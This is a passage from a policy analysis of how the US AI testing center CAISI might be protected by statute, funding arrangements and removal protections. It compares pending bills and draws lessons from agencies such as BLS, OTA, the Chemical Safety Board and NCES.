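The bill that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is its 22 June version, drafted for the committee's vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much broader proposal that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two senators from each party introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. The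 table covers only the parts of each text that concern the center.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "Shall" be in NIST | Commerce secretary "shall" establish it; no location within the department | "Shall" be in NIST |
| Testing | "Shall" evaluate systems from the US and foreign adversaries | "Shall" evaluate systems from the US and foreign competitors | Assessing AI systems is one of its listed functions |
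| Publishing its own evaluations | "May" | No specific duty | No duty; "may" release aggregated, deidentified information |
| Other required publications | A definition of the systems it covers, within 180 days | Periodic summaries of outside audits; security guidance | Security tools and guidance |
| Yearly report to Congress | Capabilities, foreign competition, budget, staffing gaps | Much the same | Contributions of an outside consortium |
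| Study of moving the center | "May" | None | None |
| End date | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | None for the center |

All three bills would make it much harder to abolish the center, because a commerce secretary who closed it would be breaking the law and a court could order the secretary to re-establish it. The two House texts would also require the center to keep testing. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also have it run a research program to benchmark what AI systems can and can't do "over time", which matters for comparability. This is close to the continuous measurement that Whittlestone and Clark asked for in 2021, but the duty is probably too broad for a court to enforce under the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling.

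The same bill protects publication much less. Under the heading "Optional publication", it lets the director release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". An earlier text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contained the same clause but also required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The version of 22 June dropped that requirement. Both texts came after the Journal reported that officials had halted the center's publications, so the drafters had a recent example of what can happen when publication is optional. They may have left it optional to keep the bill uncontroversial.

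A reasonable argument for "may" is that developers give CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, and fewer would do so if the center had to publish everything it found. The two House texts forbid the center to release information from a company without the company's consent, and exempt that information from public records requests. A bill could protect secrets and still require the center to publish a short summary of each evaluation, or at least a yearly count of the evaluations it completed and withheld, but none of the three bills does.

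The clauses on the center's location matter because of the reported plan to move CAISI's senior officials to the White House. The AI Security and Innovation Act would prevent a president from formally moving the center out of NIST without Congress's approval. The Great American AI Act draft would let the commerce secretary put it elsewhere. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, places it only "within the Department of Commerce". Neither text would stop staff from reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement former officials described to the AP.

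The transfer study is optional. It would examine whether the center should join another agency in the Commerce Department or become an agency itself. If the commerce secretary conducts the study, the secretary must send it to Congress. The study would not assess a move to the White House. Its main use would be to let a sympathetic secretary argue for more authority and money.

### Whether the June order would have been unlawful

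Even if Congress had passed the AI Security and Innovation Act before June 2026, the instruction to pause public reports on models would almost certainly have been lawful. The Act would have let the director decide when publishing was appropriate, so the director could have decided after a call from the White House that it wasn't.

The best argument against this conclusion is that the bill gives the decision to the center's director, while the order reportedly came from Cairncross and other officials. Legal scholars disagree about whether presidents may direct a decision that Congress has given to an executive official. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that they normally may. Peter Strauss argued in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that they may only supervise it. In practice the dispute might not matter much, because the bill does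 not stop the commerce secretary from replacing a director who refused.

Under the bill, the administration would have had to keep sending Congress a yearly report comparing American and foreign systems and describing new capabilities that affect national security. That is an improvement on the present arrangement, where members have had to ask by letter. But the bill doesn't require the report to be unclassified or public, and a yearly report can't replace evaluations published soon after a model's release.

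The Great American AI Act draft would also have allowed the June order, which concerned the center's own reviews of models. The draft's duty to publish covers the combined findings of independent auditors the center would license to inspect developers, and the center's responses to those findings. An order that also stopped the audit summaries could have been challenged, but the draft requires them only "periodically", with no date, and lets the director redact whatever might harm national security or public safety. Developers would still have had to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they released a new frontier model, because an instruction to CAISI wouldn't affect that duty.

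The order would also have been lawful under the Senate bill, and the center might have had less to publish. Only the center and the company concerned could see material that the company had marked confidential. The bill expressly permits publishing only aggregated information that doesn't identify its source, so a cautious lawyer might advise against naming the model in a report based on confidential material. The center could still report freely on open-weight models like DeepSeek's, which it can test without the developer's help.

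Both House texts provided that CAISI's director "shall be included" in any process on AI policy that the president's executive office convenes among agencies. CAISI had no such guarantee last summer. Had either text been law, the director could have claimed a place in the work on hacking tests that Trump ordered on 2 June, if that work counted as a process convened by the executive office. But that place would not have included a right to publish what came out of the meetings.

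### Status in December 2026 and prospects in the new Congress

None of the three had become law by December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously in June, after postponing disagreements about money and staff. The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte himself called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

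The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. MeriTalk noted that the committee had approved a version of it by voice vote in 2024. That version did not become law either. Lawmakers have thus agreed in committee at least twice that the center should have a statute, but they have found it harder to get a vote of a full chamber.

The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July they put part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. One of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam,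 was pressing for a committee vote that month (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

By mid-September, the window for passing a law before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus. Even so, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and fellow Republican Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

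The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bills it has not passed will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take the majority that month. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that the industry group Chamber of Progress was already asking them to act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

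A statute for CAISI has a fair chance, since members of both parties have sponsored one and the administration still uses the center. A duty to publish is less likely, because Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Sponsors might do better to attach the duty to a larger bill that Congress is eager to pass. The two House texts would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him.

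The new majority's committee chairs can also act without a new law, by holding hearings and subpoenaing the evaluations that CAISI has completed since June. The administration might resist the subpoenas or classify the results, but it would have to respond to a legal demand rather than just a letter.

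## Money: lapses, withheld funds and contracts

The new Congress will also write the budgets that pay for CAISI. In US law, an authorization permits a program and its spending, often up to a stated sum. A separate act, called an appropriation, supplies the money, normally for one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, but a one-year appropriation runs out unless Congress passes another. Opponents therefore have to win a vote to repeal a program's mandate, but they can sometimes cut off its money by blocking the next appropriation.

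If Congress passes neither full-year funding nor a stopgap by 1 October, most civilian offices have to send staff home. The lapse that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days and left the country without an official inflation figure for October. President Trump did not sign the act providing NIST's full-year funding until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

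### A statute without money: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on technical questions. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to start their budget cuts with Congress itself. Some also thought the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was slow or biased against weapons they favored. Congress left it only enough money to shut down, and it closed at the end of September 1995.

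The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment balanced its board between the parties so that neither would see it as an enemy, but this did not protect its funding from a majority looking for savings. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute that created the office, so it could reopen the office with one line in a spending bill, without passing a new statute. House appropriators proposed $6 million for that in 2019, but the final act left it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of the office's work.

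### Money that Congress provides and the executive withholds

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecasts hunger in about 30 countries from satellite rainfall data and local reports on harvests, prices and conflict. The US Agency for International Development started it in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia, and paid contractors to do much of the work. Congress had already provided the money when Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025. The contractors had to stop work, and within about two weeks the public website was offline. Some forecasts returned around the end of June. Satellites kept recording rainfall throughout, but local data that nobody collected that spring is much harder to recover.

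Impoundment is the executive's withholding of money that the legislature has provided. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend billions. Under the Act, a president may delay spending within a fiscal year for a few practical reasons, but not because of opposition to the policy. To cancel the money, the president must ask Congress to rescind it, and may withhold it for up to 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money.

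In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45-day review period ends. If Congress does nothing, the money is lost, although under the Impoundment Control Act it should be released. Trump used the tactic in late August 2025 on $4.9 billion of foreign aid. GAO considers it illegal, but the administration argues that the Act sets no deadline for sending a request.

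On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of this money. The majority thought the Act probably prevents the aid groups that sued from enforcing it through the Administrative Procedure Act. The order was provisional and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful. The prohibition on impoundment still stood at the start of 2026, but the order left contractors and grant recipients with little prospect of enforcing it. Enforcement is now mainly left to GAO, which sued only once in the Act's first fifty years, in 1975.

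The disputes continued in July 2026, when lawmakers at a House hearing asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that Kratsios, who also reportedly helps manage CAISI, was not aware of the details. Senators have responded in their 2027 spending bills by strengthening requirements for agencies to report their spending plans, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such reports would reveal a freeze sooner but would not force agencies to spend the money.

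### A contract that nearly ran out: the CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security teams can tell they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has operated the program since 1999. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, pays for it by contract. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

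CISA later said it had never been short of money for the program and the problem was contract administration. If so, the world's main list of software flaws came within a day of losing its funding even though nobody had decided to end it. A contract's end date works like a sunset clause that few people outside the agency know about. The risk also applies to AI monitoring, because Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would have had universities and companies do much of the measuring under contract.

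Members of the program's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, within a day of the letter, and said they had been planning it for a year. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. A 2022 directive had already required that database, which still relies heavily on CVE numbers. CISA arranged to keep paying MITRE beyond March 2026, and the extension ended without another emergency. The foundation had not taken over by then, and the catalogue still depended on one government customer.

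### A president proposes abolition: the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants and publishes its findings. It cannot fine anyone. Congress created it in 1990 but provided no operating money until fiscal 1998, so the board existed only in law for its first seven years.

Trump proposed abolishing the board in every budget of his first term, and Congress funded it each time. His fiscal 2026 budget again proposed closing it, this time by the end of September 2026. Congress instead gave it roughly its usual $14 million, in the same package that funded NIST. The package passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

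A president's budget is only a request, and the board has its own account in the spending act, so legislators can easily see when a president has proposed no funding for it. The board has survived, but the inspector general who audits it warned in 2018 that repeated proposals to abolish it made it harder to recruit and keep staff. An AI testing center would probably have more trouble with this, since its specialists can easily find better-paid work elsewhere.

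### Longer-lasting money and what it costs

Congress can give an agency funds that last longer than a year, or let it raise some of its own. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending act for 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would do both for the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. It would provide $590 million, of which $102 million would stay available until September 2028 and $12 million would come from fees.

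Multi-year funding can keep an office running through a lapse, and a president can't use a pocket rescission on money that remains available for another year. But legislators give up some of their yearly control, and the funding isn't protected from Congress. For decades Congress paid for public broadcasting two years in advance to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 a Republican majority cancelled $1.1 billion of that money at Trump's request, and the corporation that distributed it began to close within weeks.

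Charging industry fees makes an agency less dependent on taxpayers, but it still depends on Congress. The Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their products. During the 2025 lapse it continued reviews with fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee, because its power to collect new fees depended on an appropriation. Congress also has to renew the drug fees every five years, after the agency and the companies have negotiated performance goals. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if a fee for AI testing were voluntary, the testers could lose a large part of their budget if one company withdrew.

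A trust fund sets aside the revenue from a particular tax for a particular purpose, so it lasts only as long as the tax does. Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic sites, drew on taxes that fell mainly on oil and chemical companies. Congress let those taxes expire at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the fund had used up its uncommitted balance. The program then relied mostly on general revenue until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022.

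### Whether industry money buys influence

The obvious objection to fees is that companies will influence the tests they pay for, and there is good evidence of this in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that studies funded by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favorable efficacy results. These studies also reached favorable conclusions more often.

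The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the health effects of air pollution, has faced this suspicion since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines founded it when neither side trusted the other's research, and each pays half of its core budget. Its directors are independent of both. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies, and another reviews the finished work. The institute publishes each study with its review, whatever the results.

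The institute's best-known project was a reanalysis of two large American studies from the 1990s, which had found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. The EPA relied on the studies when it tightened its standards in 1997, and industry groups demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The researchers gave the institute access instead, and it commissioned a team under the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski to repeat the analysis. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which strengthened the case for rules that would cost the institute's carmaker sponsors money.

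The institute has also published results that were awkward for the EPA. In 2002 researchers it supported at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of how much daily deaths rise with particle pollution. The institute organized a review of this and similar studies and published corrected figures in 2003. The main estimate fell by about half, but the effect remained.

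These cases show that an institute with industry money can publish findings its sponsors dislike, but not how often sponsors have steered it away from a question, because studies that nobody commissioned leave no results to examine. The same industry behaved differently without a government partner. Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the supplier Bosch founded their own research group in 2007. The group, which closed in 2017, paid for an experiment that exposed monkeys to exhaust from a Volkswagen rigged to run cleaner in laboratory tests. The comparison suggests that shared control and a duty to publish matter more than whether industry pays, but two organisations are a small sample.

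The Boston institute's arrangement has weaknesses too. The EPA's half of the funding still depends on Congress and on an administration willing to spend it. The work is also slow. Krewski's team took about three years, and an AI model would be obsolete by then.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Companies that opted in would pay fees for audits, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit and assign the auditors, so no developer could choose its own. This would remove an auditor's incentive to please a particular customer. The scheme would still depend on companies choosing to join.

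Some industry money already reaches a government testing body. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, and Microsoft has also pledged support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money is for research, so OpenAI is not paying for tests of its own models. But UK AISI does test those models, and it would be easier to criticise if such gifts became a large share of its budget.

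### CAISI's budget

Congress funds NIST through an annual appropriations act for the commerce, justice and science agencies, and CAISI's share appears in the act's explanatory statement. In the fiscal 2026 statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI much less than $10 million without contradicting the statement.

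Even a minimum in such a statement does not usually bind an agency legally. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency with a lump-sum appropriation may generally choose among the permitted uses, whatever congressional committees have said they expect. Agencies usually comply anyway because the same committees will write next year's bill. Congress has usually let NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so a pocket rescission is unlikely to work. But an administration could cut off CAISI's funding without impoundment by having NIST spend CAISI's share on other research. The Chemical Safety Board is better protected against this because it has its own account.

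CAISI's $10 million appropriation is the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models it tests have become far more capable. In July, Transformer put the center's total funds for this year at about $15 million. The other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool that normally lends agencies money to improve their computer systems. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its current funds unless Congress replaces them.

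Members of both parties say they want to give the center more money. Obernolte, the House bill's Republican sponsor, told the July hearing that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had said she would have supported an amendment for that sum. Kratsios agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", since the specialists it needs can earn more in industry.

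The bill still authorizes only $20 million a year. Transformer reports a more technical reason for this, in addition to the uncertainty Obernolte cited. A rule bars such bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Transformer also reports that the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, while Roll Call and FedScoop say Obernolte offered one and withdrew it. Both accounts may be true, since members sometimes make a point by raising an amendment they know cannot proceed. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act still includes the $100 million. Either sum would only permit funding, and appropriators could continue to provide $10 million.

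Congress has not finished its appropriations for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill for NIST and the other science agencies on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists artificial intelligence among the fields where it wants to support research at NIST and two other agencies. A shorter summary from the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention CAISI. The House bill would cut NIST's research money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose it. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work, as a Senate Appropriations Committee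 summary noted, so a deep cut is not the most likely outcome.

NIST is funded by a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December. Stopgaps generally continue the previous year's rate of spending and rule out new activities, so CAISI can't plan on an increase until Congress passes a full-year act. If Congress passes neither a full-year act nor another stopgap by then, CAISI might have to suspend most of its testing.

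### UK AISI's budget and the two ratios

Published comparisons of the two centers differ, probably because they start from different figures for both. ABC News reported in November that CAISI gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer had written in July that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, plans to spend £60 million a year on the institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million the year before. UK AISI itself still gives the older figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* equates £120 million with $161 million. At that rate, the current £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and the older £66 million is about $89 million, almost six times the $15 million that includes the loan. The ratio of eight is better for comparing the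 governments' long-term commitments, because the American loan is temporary.

UK AISI also knows its planned budget several years ahead. The department's plans were its first multi-year budget since 2022, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the greater security they gave in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025). Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can count on winning that vote, so British offices do not close for lack of an appropriation as American ones do. The plan is not law, however, so a chancellor could cut UK AISI's money at the next budget.

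So far, political change has brought UK AISI more money. Ministers under Keir Starmer set the four-year plan in 2025. In October 2026 the chancellor in Andy Burnham's government, also Labour, added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the Treasury spreads the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, UK AISI will have £100 million a year in total, about 13 times CAISI's current appropriation.

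## Leaders and staff: dismissal, fixed terms and expertise

A bigger budget helps a testing body only if it can hire and keep specialists and its director is willing to publish their findings. A government that dislikes the findings can replace the director or staff instead of changing the law or the budget, which is often quicker and rarely needs a vote.

Dismissing a director also warns the remaining staff. If the post stays empty, nobody has the standing to refuse a minister. An acting head can refuse, but may be refusing the official who will choose the permanent head. Layoffs remove the people who know how a measurement works. *Trump Administration Attacks on Scientific Integrity* (2025), written by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives an example from a federal system for monitoring the health of new mothers. State and local programs appear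 to have kept their funding in 2025, but some had to stop collecting data after layoffs among the federal employees they relied on.

Fear of punishment can have the same effect without a dismissal. Staff who expect trouble may pick a safer topic or soften a sentence without leaving a record. Most of the 57 cases of interference in science that the Democratic staff counted over eight months were dismissals, canceled funding and deleted web pages, which do leave a record. Nobody has a comparable count of the reports that scientists decided not to write.

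### The labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, as USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* reports. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also accused McEntarfer, a Biden appointee, of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris.

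BLS routinely revises these figures. It publishes its first estimate when only about 60% of the employers in its sample have reported, revises it twice as more respond, and later corrects it against nearly complete unemployment insurance records. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) shows the estimate of job growth for July 2023 changing from 187,000 to 157,000, then to 236,000, 184,000 and 148,000.

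The revisions that led Trump to fire McEntarfer were larger than usual, but they had an ordinary explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* attributes nearly half of them to government employers, largely in state and local education, who often report late. The economics blog Econbrowser (2025) examined past two-month revisions as a share of total employment and concluded that, by the standard Trump applied to McEntarfer, presidents should have fired six earlier commissioners, including William Beach, who served under Trump.

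The election charge fits the record even less well. In August 2024, about eleven weeks before the vote, BLS announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, a figure cited in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. An agency working for Harris would have had good reason to withhold that. Later corrections also suggest that the bureau's early figures for 2025 made job growth under Trump look stronger than it was. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of that year's job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, according to NACS's *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026).

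Trump's own economists did not support the charge. Stephen Miran, then his chief economic adviser, told Axios that the bureau needed "fresh eyes" on its revisions but did not call the numbers rigged. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Brett Matsumoto, whom Trump later nominated as commissioner, told senators he did not believe the data had been fabricated.

Miran's concern about data quality was reasonable, since the share of employers answering the survey fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025. GAO found that BLS had still met its own goals for revision size in every fiscal year from 2020 to 2025, although it relaxed one of them during the pandemic. GAO also found that the administration had abolished three committees of outside advisers in 2025 and that BLS had no plan for replacing their advice. Abolishing the committees was an odd choice if the administration wanted more accurate data.

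### A year without a commissioner

McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. He then chose Matsumoto, who had worked at BLS since 2015. According to Mutikani (2026), the Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, hours after BLS published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* states that he took office four days later.

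There is no sign that the dismissal changed the figures. BLS reported job losses in several months under Wiatrowski. Reuters (2026) reported that in late August, under Matsumoto, BLS announced that job growth in the year to March had been slightly weaker than it had estimated. Career staff compile the figures by published methods and release them on a fixed schedule, so a commissioner who feared dismissal would have trouble altering them unnoticed. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in method and that BLS will announce it in advance.

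A director who fears dismissal could delay or skew AI evaluations more easily than the bureau's monthly reports. Evaluations follow no monthly calendar, the testers choose which tasks to run, and few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model. The bureau's experience is therefore encouraging mainly for monitors that adopt similar routines.

BLS has lost expertise. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, by one estimate that Mutikani cites, and most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026) that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, but that lost trust and withheld resources might do more damage in the long run.

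### Fixed terms and acting heads

McEntarfer's four-year term was due to run until January 2028. But the statute, reproduced on GovInfo, sets the term at "four years, unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal, so Trump didn't have to prove his accusation. A term like this sets an end date and perhaps makes an early dismissal more embarrassing, but it doesn't forbid one.

Two other US statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the National Center for Education Statistics, have heads with fixed terms, according to the American Statistical Association's *Leadership of the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2013). The heads of all three agencies left in 2025 before their terms ended. The Census director resigned, and the Education Department put the education statistics commissioner on leave. The association's page, last updated in August 2026, lists acting heads at six of the 13 main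 statistical agencies.

Federal law limits how long someone may act in a post that requires Senate confirmation, generally to 210 days. But the count can start again when a president withdraws a nominee, as it did in November 2026 at the Food and Drug Administration, according to sources linked in AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026). The limit doesn't apply to CAISI because its director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so CAISI's acting head can stay indefinitely.

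### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of the independent agency

Congress could have protected the commissioner better by letting presidents dismiss a commissioner only for reasons listed in law. Until the summer of 2026, this was the standard way to make a US agency independent. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave members of dozens of other commissions similar protection. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats without citing any of these reasons, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

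Slaughter lost 6–3 on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority held that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises that power. The majority overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

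The Federal Reserve is the main exception, because of its distinct history. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold an order keeping Fed governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to remove, in office during her lawsuit, Ballotpedia reported.

The Court also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that only tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore be allowed a director whom the president couldn't fire. CAISI probably wouldn't qualify, because it is part of an executive department and does that department's work, though no court has considered the question. A monitor that could fine companies for refusing access would almost certainly be exercising executive power. Congress may have to choose between giving a monitor such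 powers and protecting its director from dismissal, or split the work between two bodies.

The ruling also makes some older evidence less useful. David Lewis's finding that agencies with boards outlasted those with a single head comes from decades when presidents generally could not replace board members over policy. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, but a president could then stop a monitor from publishing anything by leaving enough seats empty.

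A law from Congress assigning publication decisions specifically to CAISI's director would not help much either. The majority wrote that executive officers "exercise the President's power, not their own", which favors the view that a president may overrule them. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints, but the commerce secretary can replace CAISI's director anyway.

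### Civil servants as removable policy staff

Below the director, most federal scientists are career civil servants. After a trial period, a manager needs a reason to dismiss them, and they can appeal. In October 2020 Trump ordered agencies to move staff who influence policy into a new category, Schedule F, without these protections. Biden revoked the order in his first days in office. Trump revived the plan in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, and the government's personnel office issued a final rule in February 2026. Mutikani reported in August that the rule would cover an estimated 50,000 employees.

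The administration argues that removing poor performers takes too long and that some officials obstruct policies that voters chose. Its rule keeps merit-based hiring and forbids political loyalty tests. But employees who suspect they were dismissed for political reasons no longer have the usual right to appeal, which makes the ban harder to enforce.

It is uncertain whether the category will include statisticians. Erica Groshen, who led BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that statisticians produce numbers that affect policy but do not influence policy in their jobs, and she feared that officials would miss the distinction. CAISI's testers may be at greater risk of being included. They write guidance and advise other agencies, so an administration could more easily describe their posts as policy work.

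The courts may weaken these protections further. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Slaughter decision could affect civil service tenure, which rests largely on 19th-century rulings about lower-ranking officers. Law professor Gillian Metzger similarly observed in the ABA Journal that the majority named no exception for civil servants.

### Education statistics without statisticians

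An agency can lose nearly all its staff while its statute remains in force, as the National Center for Education Statistics did in 2025. In February the Education Department canceled many of the research contracts the center relied on and put its commissioner, Peggy Carr, on leave. In March the department laid off almost all of the center's roughly 100 employees, reportedly leaving three.

The center runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the tests that let Americans compare pupils' results across states and decades. A separate National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988, chooses the subjects and the schedule. The board survived the layoffs, but it depends on the center to administer the tests. In February 2025 the department canceled a test of 17-year-olds in a series that began in the early 1970s. In April the board dropped more than a dozen tests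 planned through 2032, to save money for the most important ones. It kept the reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8, which the law requires every two years.

The board's independence was useful because it let specialists decide what to cut, but it could not supply the missing staff. The tests that survived best were those Congress had required by subject, grade and date. A required publication date similarly gives supporters of the climate assessment something to enforce.

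Before the 2025 cuts, the American Statistical Association had warned of such weaknesses in *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2024), an assessment of the 13 main federal statistical agencies conducted with researchers at George Mason University. The team rated legal protection for each agency's professional autonomy, support from its parent department, and its budget and staffing. Legal protection varied widely and was weak at many agencies, and more than half of the 13 had less purchasing power than in 2009.

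In its December 2025 update, the association judged that conditions had become much worse. Many agencies had lost a fifth or more of their staff within a year, and the education center was an extreme case. The association also reported that the share of American adults who trusted federal statistics had fallen from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. McEntarfer was dismissed between the two surveys, but much else happened in that period, and a five-point change is too small to attribute to one event.

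### Canada, Britain and Greece

Two of Canada's chief statisticians resigned in protest, one in 2010 over the government's decision to make part of the census voluntary and the other in 2016 over control of the agency's computers. Parliament then strengthened the position by amending the Statistics Act in 2017. The chief statistician now has a renewable five-year term, which the cabinet can end early only for cause. The law also gives the chief statistician authority over methods and over the timing and content of releases.

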